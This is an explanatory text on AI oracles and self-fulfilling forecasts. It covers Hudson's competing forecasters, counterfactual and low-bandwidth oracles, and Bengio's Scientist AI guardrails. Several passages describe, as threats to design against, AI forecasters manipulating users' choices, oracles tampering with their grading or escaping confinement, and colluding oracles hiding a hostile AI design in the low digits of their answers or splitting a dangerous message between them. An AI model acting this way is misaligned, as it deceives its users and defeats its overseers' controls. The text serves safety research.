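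The general proof looks for an equilibrium, a set of reports that no forecaster could improve on by changing only its own:

1. A forecaster who is honest about every action can't expect a negative score, because its own error is zero and the others' errors can't be less than zero.
2. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every forecaster expects exactly zero.
3. Suppose some report makes an action look better than the best action really is. The user takes an action with such a report. At least one forecaster could then be honest about it without changing the choice, and would expect a positive score, which contradicts step 2.
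4. Suppose somebody understates the best action. Another forecaster could report it truthfully, the user would take it, and the truthful forecaster would again expect a positive score.
5. In equilibrium, therefore, everyone is honest about the best action, nothing else looks better, and the user takes it.

Hudson also proved that any symmetric rule that secures the best action and an honest forecast of its results, whatever consistent preferences the user has, must consist of the forecaster's own score minus the average of the others' scores, plus at most a term that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident and will have to build this kind of competition deliberately. The bonus for a successful repair isn't a counterexample, since it isn't symmetric.

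### What the user learns about the other options

The guarantee covers the action the user takes, but is much weaker for the others. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about B, but may lose nothing either. If it falsely reported 0.5 for B, its rival could make it lose only by getting the city to choose B. To do that, the rival would have to forecast more than 0.6 for B, which would be an even bigger error. The city therefore learns that B is worse than A, but not by how much.

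Lies about close alternatives are riskier. If B really had a 0.55 chance and one forecaster reported 0.3, the rival could get the city to pick B by reporting 0.61, and would gain about 0.06.

A user who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this lets the user exclude any action too bad to risk. Another rule gets honest forecasts for every action by always taking an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. This rule is far too fragile to use, because the slightest error in anyone's forecast may lead the user to take an arbitrary action.

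The user also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In one of Hudson's examples, a diner asks which restaurant to choose without saying what they would order. A forecaster could predict a disappointing meal, which could lead the diner to order something cheap. More detailed options leave less room for such influence, but there can be millions of them. The user can split them into two groups, ask how things would turn out if the final choice came from each group, keep the better group, and repeat until one option is left. Narrowing down a million options this way takes about 20 comparisons.

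### The experiments

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights set the probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences chose better-looking actions more often. Ordinary gradient descent does not account for a forecast's influence on events, so Hudson made the training include how forecasts changed the user's choice.

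A forecaster trained alone became more accurate than any other on the actions the user took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving around then. The worse its forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the user away from that action. When forecasters competed, accuracy on both measures kept rising, and so did the user's results.

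The competing forecasters were versions of one network. In one set-up, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts.

A second experiment began with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between slightly different forecasts removed more of this behaviour, and faster, than ending the reward for influence. Competition against an identical copy did about as well as ending the reward. The 2024 version of Hudson's paper suggests that differing forecasts worked better because the user tried a wider range of actions. The version published in 2025 instead suggests that the forecaster with the more accurate forecast gains if the user takes the action in question. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

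The results held when Hudson used squared error, more than two forecasters or the average of the forecasts. They show that training can find the honest equilibrium in a world built to satisfy most of the theorem's assumptions. Hudson names real-world data as the next step.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the rival mistakenly believes, and reports, that A has a 0.45 chance and B a 0.5 chance. If the better-informed forecaster tells the truth, the city picks A and the forecaster gains 0.02. If it reports 0.4 for A and 0.05 for B, the city picks B because of the rival's mistake, and the forecaster gains 0.20. The better-informed forecaster therefore has an incentive to steer the city toward the option its rival is most wrong about. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information as an open problem. It is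 a serious one because a user who consults several experts usually hopes that they know different things.

Two copies of the same model would have nearly the same information, but they might also reason alike. Colluding to improve their scores would be pointless, because the scores always sum to zero and either forecaster could gain by breaking the agreement. But two forecasters that both favored B for some other reason could still agree to forecast a bad outcome for A. Each would score zero, so the score alone would not deter them.

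Copies may undermine the competition without agreeing to do so. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes systems that consider only what their answers cause from systems that also consider what their answers reveal about similar systems. A forecaster of the second kind might reason that its copy will report whatever it reports. It would then expect every report to earn zero, so the competition would give it no reason to be accurate. Hudson's training treated the copy's forecast as fixed, which avoids rewarding such reasoning, but a capable system could still adopt it.

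The method also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes only through the user's decision. If they affect outcomes in other ways, a forecaster can win by making its rival wrong. In the factory example from the previous section, the chance of closure is 0.1 + 0.8p after a published forecast of p. Suppose the newspaper prints one forecaster's number while a rival submits a sealed forecast of 0.5. If the first forecaster announces 1, the chance of closure becomes 0.9. Measured against that chance, its squared error is 0.01 and the rival's is 0.16.

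The newspaper could fix this by letting the rival read the printed forecast before replying in secret. The rival would then answer 0.9, and the first forecaster would do best to print the honest 0.5. But for the bank, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would score equally, as they do under Boeken and colleagues' method, so competition wouldn't determine which one to print.

Conditional questions don't settle that choice either, because no single person makes it. A regulator can ask what would happen with and without a deposit guarantee and then pick one, but thousands of depositors can't compare the outcomes and then choose together to stay calm. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about shares. Investors as a group would rather see the price rise, but each one who hears that it will fall does better to sell.

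### Conditioning a language model on an observation

Hubinger and colleagues consider how people might put conditional questions to a large language model. They treat the model as a predictor of data collected from the world, much as another system might predict what a camera will show. A prompt then works as an observation, and the model predicts what text would follow given that the prompt exists. For example, someone could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the report written a year later.

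Unlike an action, an observation also changes what the model infers about the past. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. When a forecast is conditional on a hospital giving a patient extra care, the model may infer that the patient was very ill and predict a high risk of death, even though the care helps. The forecast partly reflects the kind of patient who usually receives the care, so it doesn't tell the hospital what effect the care would have.

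The model also predicts only what people or instruments would record. If a user always picks the action whose predicted recordings show the happiest people, the people may only look happy on camera. Competition between forecasters wouldn't help, because both would predict the same misleading recording. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that planning directly with such a model would probably require some access to its internal representation of the world. They suggest that forecasts of an action's effects over a few days to a week might be safe enough to use, though still quite risky. They would also more readily trust a forecast that releasing a powerful AI will ruin the world than a forecast that everything will look fine.

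Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if people refused every plan with a bad forecast, the self-fulfilling forecasts that remained might not be good. They say this would favour futures that are predictable and look good to the people reading the forecasts, who are poor judges of a distant and unfamiliar world.

Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model about worlds where its predictions have no influence, but other AI systems complicate this. Another system might predict what the model would have said, and people might act on that. Two similar models might also treat their answers as linked, and each could then improve its accuracy by choosing an answer that becomes self-fulfilling when both give it. They conclude that users would probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI, for instance by changing some detail of the past.

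The less likely the world that such conditions describe, the more probability the model should assign to a hidden cause, such as a deceptive AI that arranged the evidence. The proposal also depends on the model being a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether that description still fits models trained on human feedback, as most commercial language models have been.

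## Oracles that answer as if unread, or from a short list

Although thousands of depositors can't jointly decide to stay calm, the newspaper can decide whether to print a forecast, so it could ask the oracle how likely a bank run would be if it printed nothing. That question has one correct answer, 0.3, which can't be self-fulfilling because it describes a week in which nobody reads it.

In 2012, a reader of Muehlhauser's taxonomy suggested how to build a predictor around such questions. A quantum random number generator would occasionally make the predictor print "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow". Any forecast it did make would describe what happens if it prints that message instead. The reader got the idea from planners, which avoid self-fulfilling loops by asking for forecasts conditional on each possible decision. Another reader had long explained the danger of self-fulfilling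 forecasts by comparing them with forecasts for a world without predictors, but had never thought of asking a predictor about that world.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a reward system. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, it would earn the highest possible reward by escaping from confinement, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. With an ordinary reward, it would give that answer. Its builders could remove this incentive by switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but then it would have no reason to give a useful one.

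Their counterfactual oracle does have a reason, because an automatic system sometimes grades an answer that nobody will ever read:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers with a number o.
2. A random draw determines whether an erasure event, E, happens.
3. Usually it doesn't. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
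4. If it does, nobody reads the answer. The automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, so its average is highest when o equals the average value of F.

Suppose that erasures happen with probability 0.01. The expected reward is then 0.01 × E[S(F, o) | E], where the second factor is the average score when nobody reads the answer. Answers that people do read add nothing, whatever their readers do next. An unread answer can't affect F, so the average of F is the same for every answer the oracle might give:

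E(F | E, o) = E(F | E).

This makes the problem like forecasting rain, where the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The best answer is o = E(F | E), the average value of F when nobody reads the forecast. The factor of 0.01 shrinks every score equally, so it doesn't change which answer is best. An answer that would free the oracle earns it nothing, because its score is already set to zero by the time anyone can act on the answer.

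Everitt and colleagues diagram this design as two copies of the world: the actual one, in which people read the answer, and another in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy. No chain of arrows leads from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so the share-price forecaster no longer gains by ruining a healthy company.

The proof requires that the oracle can't influence the draw. If the reward is minus the squared error, an erased answer usually earns a negative reward and a read answer earns zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would try to get its answers read. The oracle must also be unable to tamper with the grading, and must optimize only its reward on the current question.

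Under these conditions the oracle can answer at any length, and one erasure can cover several questions. The oracle can also report which of several outcomes is most likely. It names an outcome and a probability o, and receives a score of 2o − o² if the outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. For an outcome with probability q, the expected score is highest when o = q, where it equals q². The oracle therefore does best by naming the most probable outcome and giving its true probability.

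### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a company's forecast, investors and customers respond, and the company makes 0.7 times the profit it would have made otherwise, plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them.

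| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Ideal counterfactual answer | Profit after people read that answer | Forecast that would stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column solves p = 0.7u + 0.6p, where u is the unread profit, so p = 1.75u.

The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. More training can't help, because it only brings the answer closer to what the profit would be if nobody read the forecast, and publishing the forecast raises the profit by 30%. If all the companies come up equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts settles at about 19, which is equivalent to missing by more than 4.

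The error persists because 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3 rather than 1. If the weight on the forecast had been 0.3, an accurate unread forecast would have stayed accurate after publication, as it does in the factory example. So an answer about an unread world can be right for readers, but the oracle's training does nothing to make it right.

The oracle also still influences the company's profit. Its forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, although the oracle gets no reward for this. A forecaster that looked for a number that would stay correct once printed would choose 10.5 and raise the profit much further.

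This experiment illustrates what the oracle learns but doesn't test the safety claim, because the network had no dangerous answer to find. Armstrong's 2019 simulation did include a cheating answer, which the counterfactual oracle ignored.

### Learning from hidden answers

An oracle that learns only from erased answers learns slowly. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 500 training examples requires about 50,000 questions. The forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises two further worries. The zero rewards for answers that people read could mislead a learner that treats them as judgments of its answers, and an untrained oracle might produce a dangerous message while guessing. Participants replied that developers can leave the zeros out of training and train the oracle on other data first. One also thought the chance of randomly producing a message that persuades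 people to release an AI was infinitesimal.

These are good replies, but it is less clear what erasures add if developers can train the oracle on past events. Wei Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that a system trained once on old data goes out of date as the world changes, whereas a counterfactual oracle keeps learning from a random sample of the questions people currently ask. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the same scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where developers choose which answers to grade only after the system has given them. If the system can't predict which answers will be graded, it can't behave well on those questions and differently on the rest.

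Alex Turner objected in a comment on Dai's post that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. Dai thought this much less likely if the machine only compares two stored numbers, but then noticed a harder problem. One oracle might have learned to make its answers match the outcomes, and another to lower the error that the machine reports. The two behave identically unless somebody tampers with the machine during training. Even the first might change an outcome if it found a way. Developers would need an oracle that tries to be accurate but acts as though it had no influence on outcomes, even when it has some. Dai called such an oracle "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

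The case for the design has a serious gap, because Armstrong and O'Rourke proved which answer earns the most reward, but not that training produces an oracle that seeks this reward and nothing else. Dai also pointed out that an oracle might expect a hostile AI or government to take over the grading before the outcome arrives. The oracle would then do best to give whatever answer the hostile party would reward. For such reasons, Dai considered it wrong or misleading to describe the designs as "both safe and useful".

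### Unread forecasts without a reward

Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concluded that it does not. His oracle is a plain predictor, which receives a record of past observations and predictions and estimates what comes next. Each erased prediction leaves a mark, e, in the record. Before making a new prediction, the oracle assumes that the mark is about to appear, even though it usually won't, and estimates

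P(next observation | record so far, e).

If no information about the prediction leaks out, this probability is the same whatever the oracle predicts, so the definition isn't circular. A predictor without a goal therefore doesn't have to choose among the bank's three accurate forecasts.

Armstrong suggested running the predictor with and without the mark and comparing the forecasts. For rain, the two agree. For the bank, the forecast with the mark is 0.3, and the one without it is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. A large difference is a sign that the forecast could manipulate people. A small difference is less informative, because if the chance of a run with the forecast unread were 0.1, the two forecasts might agree even though printing 0.9 would still cause a collapse.

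The predictor needs some real erasures in its record to learn what follows them. The oracle in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) doesn't need them. It always shows people its answer, but it chooses the answer for an imagined world in which they see a blank screen. Since nobody ever sees a blank screen, the oracle has to learn from other data, and Holtman suggests using occasions when people asked a different question. A depositor who has just read a forecast of wheat prices knows no more about the bank than one who has read nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because a depositor who expected a forecast about the bank and found a blank space might wonder what the newspaper was hiding.

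### What an unread answer is good for

An oracle that answers as if unread relies on a premise that becomes false when people read the answer. Heitzig argues that the premise was false from the start, because people who consult an oracle know that they will read its answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig would rather ask what happens after people read the answer, and report a set of probabilities.

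This is a good objection in the case of the founder who wants to know whether her start-up will succeed. She and her investors will read the forecast, so she has little use for the chance of success in a world where they don't. But answering as if unread is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to be self-defeating. If an oracle forecasts that hospitals will run out of beds, a health ministry that reads the forecast can prevent the shortage, making the forecast wrong.

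How wrong the answer becomes depends on how readers react to it. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* warned that the error could be arbitrarily large if the forecast is manipulative enough and enough people see it. Another hoped that the effects would be small, since the oracle doesn't select forecasts for their effects on the world. That is plausible for most questions, but unintended effects can still be large, as in the election example.

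Answers given as if unread may also become less useful as people come to rely on oracles. In the 2012 discussion, one reader imagined governments and businesses that depended on forecasts, and an oracle that kept predicting the economic crash that would follow if the forecasts stopped. Another described officials who wait another day whenever they receive no forecast, so the oracle correctly predicts that they will wait. Restricting questions to events before the next forecast, such as tomorrow's share prices, helps with the crash, since an economy can probably manage for a day without one answer, but it doesn't help with officials who wait.

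A better remedy is for people to decide in advance what they will do after an erasure, and then do it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased, because otherwise the automatic system has no outcome to grade the answer against. In *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing between research teams. The funder promises that after an erasure it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. The funder then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform a random rival.

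Such promises can be burdensome. If 1% of answers are erased, doctors have to test about one treatment in a hundred without the oracle's advice. The promise also has the same weakness as random choice in a decision market. Nobody would believe that doctors will test a treatment that looks deadly, so the oracle can't be rewarded for explaining exactly how deadly it is.

*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best entries, of which Dai's were the most useful, had the oracle describe what people would have achieved if they had done a piece of work themselves. For example, a committee of engineers might promise to spend a year designing a water purifier if the oracle's answer is erased. If the answer isn't erased, the committee immediately receives a prediction of the design it would have produced. With erasures at 1%, the committee gets about 99 predicted designs for each year of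 real work. Heitzig's objection matters little here, because a good purifier design is just as good if the engineers who would have produced it never saw the oracle's answer. The predicted design could still be dangerous. Dai warned that an oracle that can only approximate human behaviour might predict something human-like with different values.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar commitment for language models. People are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a prompt implying that they did may raise the probability the model assigns to a deceptive AI being involved. Ignoring the predictor would be less strange if people had agreed to do so whenever a quantum random number came up a certain way. But the model has only evidence of the draw, and it may assign some probability to somebody having faked the result. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach.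 The problem is probably smaller for an oracle trained on real erasures, because its training includes ignored answers.

### When other oracles are running

Suppose that an erasure leaves the newspaper with no forecast, and the editor asks another oracle the same question. The first oracle may foresee this. It has to predict what happens when its own answer is hidden, and what happens is that the newspaper prints the substitute's answer. Leaving aside the small chance that both answers are erased, the bank example works out as follows:

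| Substitutes available | First oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.20 |
| Three | 0.16 |

Each substitute has the same effect as one of the newspaper's daily corrections, so the answers approach the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.1. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. People want E(F | E₁, E₂), the average outcome when both answers are hidden.

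An entire industry may not follow that rule, even if one newspaper can. A commenter on Dai's post described several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to predict the stock market. When one group's forecast is erased, the others remain public. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the other oracles have influenced, and together they may learn to make manipulative predictions. The groups could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that all the forecasts are erased together. But competitors may not agree to that, or even know about one another's oracles.

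Oracles might also help each other deliberately, a possibility that a reader had already raised in 2012. Armstrong describes one way in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when its own answer is hidden, and at those times people can usually read the other oracle's answer. Each oracle could therefore hide in its answer the design of a hostile AI that would give the other a perfect score. If it used only the least significant digits, it would lose little accuracy. With illustrative numbers, one oracle's average score when its answer is erased might be:

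| | The other oracle is honest | The other oracle hides a design |
|---|---|---|
| This oracle is honest | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| This oracle hides a design | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Whatever the other oracle does, this one scores 0.01 more by being honest, so an oracle that considers only what its own answer causes will be honest. But a "superrational" oracle assumes that a similar oracle will make the same choice. It compares the 0.80 it would score if both were honest with the 0.99 it would score if both hid the design, and it hides the design. Two such oracles can cooperate in this way without communicating.

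Making one's own oracle consider only what its answer causes may not be enough. The hostile AI could check what both oracles had written and reward only an oracle that had hidden a design in return for the other doing so. The score of 1.00 in the table might then fall to zero, and an oracle that expected its partner to hide a design would do best to hide one too. A designer could try to prevent this by making the oracle first assume it will give a harmless answer, work out how the other oracle would respond, and then choose its own best answer to that response. This prevents the deal, but the oracle may then be wrong about what the other one will do.

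Armstrong did not think superrational oracles would automatically behave like this, since their behavior depends on how they reason, what rewards they receive and what precautions people take. The plot also requires oracles that can design a hostile AI and readers who end up building it. Today's forecasters are far from that situation, but Armstrong and O'Rourke meant their guarantee to cover an oracle of any intelligence.

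A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that something similar could happen without any cooperation. One oracle predicts share prices, another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world in which it is switched off but the other is running. Suppose both predictions happen to encode the same hostile AI. In each simulation, the other oracle's prediction brings the AI into existence, and the AI manipulates prices or harvests until they encode it as well. Both predictions are then consistent. The commenter proposed that each oracle should assume that every simulation of itself also returns nothing, which would leave the other to act as a single, safe oracle. Another participant questioned whether the other oracle would know about this assumption. The example doesn't explain why the oracles would settle on those predictions rather than ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that this outcome is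 likely.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, shows people every answer but limits what the answers can contain. The oracle chooses from a list that its builders have judged safe, perhaps only "yes" and "no". For questions that need longer answers, the builders estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The oracle might still gain by escaping, but it can't give an answer that isn't on the list.

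The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose the list contains n companies, and the oracle earns

(n − r)/(n − 1),

where r is the rank of the company it named when people compare all the companies' share performance a week later. With five companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the second best earns 0.75, and naming the worst earns nothing. The oracle is in effect answering the question "which share will do best?".

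The design can also handle questions with no obvious correct answer. For example, a funder looking for a promising research project could fund the oracle's choice and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective. But people who know which project the oracle chose may give it more help or assess it more kindly, so the funder would do well to keep the choice secret from anyone helping or assessing the projects.

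Each reward must depend on only one answer. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose five-bit messages, which allow 32 answers, are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. The builders might ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if people can check the first half and reward the first oracle before asking for the second half. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. The oracles don't have to be superrational to do this, because the second can read the first half and complete it.

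Restricting the list does not stop the oracle from making its answers come true. Consider three shares, and suppose that being named by the oracle raises a share's growth by either one or five percentage points:

| Company | Weekly growth if the oracle says nothing | Growth if named, weak influence | Growth if named, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| B | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| C | 3% | 4% | 8% |

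If the oracle's influence is weak, it earns the full reward only by naming A. If it names B, B's share price grows by 5%, which is still less than A's 6%. If its influence is strong, the share price of whichever company it names grows most, so all three answers earn the full reward. In reality growth is uncertain, and the oracle would do best to name the company whose share price readers could most reliably push to the top.

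Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer when the oracle says nothing is still the best after it answers. The question about shares has this property when the answer's influence is weak. For such questions, a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one, and nobody has to hide the answer. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. People can tell these two kinds of question apart only if they know how strongly readers will react, which they rarely do.

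Even a one-bit answer can cause a bank run. Suppose the newspaper's oracle may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether there will be a run, earns one point for being right, and has readers who treat the two answers as forecasts of 1 and 0. It would be right with probability 0.92 if it answered "no" and 0.95 if it answered "yes", so it answers "yes". That raises the bank's chance of a run from 30% to 95%. The short list still serves the purpose Armstrong and O'Rourke intended, because neither answer would free the oracle.

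Builders could combine the two designs by letting the oracle choose from a short list and rewarding it only after erasures. The newspaper's oracle would then answer "no", because the chance of no run is 70% if nobody reads the forecast. Printing "no" would cut the risk of a run to about 8%. But if the risk with an unread forecast had been 70%, the same oracle would have answered "yes", and printing that would have raised the risk to 95%. The oracle would have made a run more likely even though it gained nothing from one.

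## Fixed rules for choosing among self-fulfilling answers

A counterfactual oracle's answer leaves out how readers will react to it. Two proposals from 2026 take those reactions into account and address how to choose among the bank's three accurate forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program that people can inspect. Heitzig tries to avoid choosing by having the oracle report a set of probabilities.

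### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is a design from LawZero, an organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network that receives a question and some context and returns a probability. Q(y | x) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y given x. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' law from a fixed starting assumption and a fixed dataset.

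Before training, another program rewrites most of the data as records of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain society published this claim on its website in 2025, and the Predictor has to assess separately whether the claim is true. It should then learn about people's goals and lies as facts about people, without learning to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues say what this rewriting must achieve but do not supply a finished method.

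They call the training consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of what its released answers cause. The rule also covers the choice of which saved version to keep. A developer who kept the version with the best record on published forecasts would break it, even if every version had learned only from old data. The Predictor may still learn about consequences as a subject. For example, the answer to "would a run follow if the newspaper printed 0.9?" depends on evidence about depositors, and training can correct the Predictor's estimate of it.

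If the bank later fails, developers may add the failure to a larger dataset for the next training run. This exception needs care, because repeated retraining on outcomes the forecaster influenced can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. The new record should at least include the forecast the newspaper printed. Otherwise the next Predictor might attribute the failure to the bank's weakness, even if the bank failed because the forecast frightened its depositors.

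Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are mirror images under the starting assumption, swapping them must make no difference to the training. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast, provided the forecast is between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range fulfils itself. A system steering the point towards +5 could forecast ¾ whenever the point was to the left of 5 and ¼ whenever it was to the right, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. But it would push the point rightwards at both −3 and +3, where the mirror symmetry requires opposite pushes. A predictor with this symmetry therefore can't steer the point towards +5.

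The mirror test still allows a predictor to home in on 0, which is its own mirror image. It also allows a predictor to push the point away from 0 on both sides, which makes each step easier to predict. The test helps only where the world has such symmetries, and a bank run, for example, is not the mirror image of a calm week. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be symmetric, rather than every half-trained network, and they concede that this symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

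### Choosing which answer to release

An earlier version of the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggested that the system could make predictions about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates its own influence instead.

To do that, it must treat a released answer as an action rather than an observation, so that publishing 0.9 changes its estimate of what depositors will do next but doesn't count as evidence that the bank was already weak. Statisticians call this an intervention and write it do(·). Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this partly by creating small artificial situations in which forecasts change outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

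A released answer q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is the fixed-point equation f(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function in place of the real one. The Predictor only estimates the chance of a run for each number the newspaper might print, and each of those questions has a single right answer. The scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor, chooses which number to print and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it might choose the consistent answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which is 0.1. If no answer is consistent, it can print the number that differs least from the Predictor's estimate for that number.

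The scaffold can also refuse to answer. A check called the guardrail compares the risk of harm if it releases an answer with the risk if it says nothing. The comparison uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. For the bank:

| Newspaper prints | Chance of a run | Log-odds | Increase over printing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | −0.85 | |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | None |
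| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.04 |

With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block 0.6 and 0.9 and let 0.1 through.

Like the exponential scoring rule, a fixed rule for choosing among self-fulfilling answers suits bank runs better than elections. In an election, the person who wrote the rule's criteria would be choosing which candidate to help. An audit would expose that choice, but the choice would still favor one candidate.

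The rule for the nearest miss can also select a harmful answer. In the intensive-care example, where only a forecast above 70% leads to extra care, a forecast of 0.7 misses the resulting 90% risk of death by 0.2. Any higher forecast cuts the risk to 20% and misses by more than 0.5. The rule therefore selects 0.7, and the patients don't get the care that would probably save them. If they also wouldn't have received it without a forecast, the guardrail detects no increase in harm and allows the answer. Bengio and colleagues say that their comparison suits settings where withholding an answer is the cautious option, which is not the case in this unit. A scaffold that ranked answers first by predicted deaths and then by the size of the miss would avoid the problem.

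All of this depends on good estimates of what would happen if the system gave answers that it never actually gives. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes training questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q?" It describes how to answer such questions accurately as an open problem.

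### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

If training reached the Bayesian posterior exactly, the Predictor would be as honest as its data allowed. Real training stops short of that, and the imperfect network it produces might happen to misjudge danger in just the way that lets a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the probability of this. In slightly simplified notation,

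P(the network is dangerous after t steps of training) ≤ C × R.

The definition of a dangerous network starts with a fixed harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A network is dangerous if releasing the answers the guardrail doesn't block would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. The proof sorts all possible networks into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, when the weights are random. C is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

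After training, at most a fraction C × R of the networks in each band are dangerous, so the probability of ending up with a dangerous network, averaged over all the bands, is also at most C × R. Nobody knows the value of R or C, but if R were, say, one in a trillion and C were a thousand, that probability would be at most one in a billion.

The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the reasons for thinking that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements about each user, or 10,000 in all. If the mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

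They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one gap in what a network has learned can produce thousands of similar errors. A Predictor that had not learned how emotional dependence builds up might misjudge all 10,000 cases for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous networks could be much more common if the relevant errors raise training loss only slightly. They conjecture that dangerous networks are rare at every level of loss, but they have not established this for any specific scenario.

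The argument about C is that consequence-invariant training doesn't directly select for dangerous networks. It could favour them only by accident, if they shared some other feature that training rewards. This is plausible but not quantitative. Researchers could test the claims by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

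The bound also measures danger by what the posterior predicts rather than by what is true, so it doesn't protect against a hazard that the data don't reveal. Another necessary assumption is that even a perfect Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. This assumption could fail, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, groups of interacting Predictors, or agents that use a Predictor as a component.

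It also has little bearing on the bank. A single printed forecast of 0.9 can ruin the bank even when the forecast is accurate. The bank's protection comes from the scaffold's rule for choosing between accurate answers.

### When people follow the oracle's plans

Critics object that an oracle is effectively an agent if people carry out its plans. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* imagined a system that only classifies chess moves by quality. It becomes a chess player once somebody plays the move it rates highest, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Another commenter said some people would ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and then install whatever it wrote. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent.

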